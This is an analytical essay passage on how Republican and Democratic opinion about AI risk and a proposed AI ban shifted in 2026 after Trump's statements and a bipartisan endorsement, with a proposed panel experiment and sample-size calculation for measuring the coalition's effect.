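Trump changed his tone on AI risk several times in 2026, which should make it easier to see whether Republicans follow him. On 2 June he signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

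Republicans wanted more than the June order offered. In an AIPI poll about a week later, they preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for review over keeping submission voluntary, by 62% to 24%.

Republicans also didn't echo the "hoax" remark. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in the two days after the remark, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 77% approved of his performance as president. But most of the rest (42% of Republicans) were unsure about his handling of AI, and those are the people he could most easily persuade if he campaigned on the subject.

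NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of the president's record on AI, and most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Over a longer period, Republican opinion has moved in Trump's direction. Republicans were less worried about AI in 2025 than in 2023, and more confident in the companies in 2026 than in 2024. This could be because he embraced the industry, but they might also have worried less because they trusted the new government to deal with any problems. The decline in their trust in businesses between 2025 and 2026 is hard to explain if Republicans simply copy Trump.

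A better test would compare answers to the same question before and after 14 September, and again after Trump's November remarks. These surveys used different questions, and the NORC interviews ended on 28 September, before Trump made those remarks.

### Why the polls can't isolate the coalition's effect

Polls can measure how much the partisan gap on a ban changed after Bannon and Rice signed the statement, but not how much it would have changed without the statement. If the gap grew by 15 points over the following year, for example, that would mean the coalition had helped a great deal if the gap would otherwise have grown by 25 points, but had made matters worse if it would have grown by only 10.

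Warnings from AI company insiders, the company heads' calls for a slowdown, Trump's "hoax" remark and the Pro-Human Assembly all came within about a week in September 2026. Interviewing for *Trump and AI* began on the day of the assembly, so nobody can tell from its results how much each event affected voters' opinions.

An election campaign was also under way. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump. People who are tired of a president may turn against the industries he favours, which would widen the partisan gap on AI regardless of who had signed a letter about it. The gap would also widen, without anyone changing their mind about AI, if some Republicans who worry about it left the party, as they may.

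The small gap between the parties may also have helped create the coalition, rather than the other way round. Republicans were the more worried party for years before Bannon signed, so he may have joined because his audience already agreed with him. Finally, these polls didn't record whether respondents had heard of the statement. If only one voter in 20 had, and opinion among them shifted by ten points as a result, the national figure would change by half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

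### A study that could

A single survey that randomly varied the names under the statement would measure only their immediate effect. To learn whether a list of signatories from both left and right keeps opinion from dividing by party, researchers would have to follow the same people for about a year. They would also have to record each person's party at the start, so that people switching parties later could not distort the result.

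Every month, one group would read a short news item about the statement that named Bannon and Rice. Other groups would read the same item with only the scientists' names or with no names. In the last round, everyone would also read what leaders of their own party had actually said about a ban. The effect of the mixed list is then:

(Democrats' support − Republicans' support, among those shown the mixed list) − (Democrats' support − Republicans' support, among those shown no names)

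A negative result means the list narrowed the gap. The researchers would also have to report each party's support separately, to show which side had moved. The table uses invented partisan gaps to show what success might look like.

| Names shown | At the start | After ten months | After reading the party leaders' positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| Scientists only | 5 points | 6 points | 19 points |
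| Bannon and Rice | 5 points | 6 points | 12 points |

After ten months, both lists would seem to work equally well. Only the last round would show that the mixed list had made people less likely to follow a cue from their own party. Without it, the study would measure opinion when little was dividing the parties, as most of the endorsement experiments did.

Such a study would have to be large. Comparing the mixed list with the unsigned version involves four groups, the Democrats and Republicans who saw each one. If each group has *n* people and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the standard error of the effect is about 1/√*n*. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a five-point effect therefore requires (2.8 ÷ 0.05)², or about 3,100, people per group and 12,500 in all, before adding the scientists. That is more than twice the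 size of the largest poll in this section. Measuring everyone's opinion beforehand might halve the number needed, because it removes much of the variation between people.

Participants would still be reading items that most voters never see, so campaigners could copy the study of Trump's vaccine video and run advertisements featuring Bannon and Rice in randomly chosen counties, then survey people there and elsewhere. Political cover depends on legislators, so it needs a different test. Researchers could send a randomly chosen half of state legislators a briefing on an AI bill that lists its supporters from both parties, send the rest the same briefing without the list, and compare how many in each group co-sponsor the bill.

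Even these studies would miss one way a coalition might work. If Bannon's support discouraged Republican leaders from attacking a ban, all Republican voters, including those in the comparison group, would hear fewer attacks. The experiment would then find no difference between the groups, even though the coalition had helped in both. Comparing states where such coalitions formed with similar states where they didn't might pick up some of that effect, but organisers probably start where agreement is easiest, which would bias the comparison.
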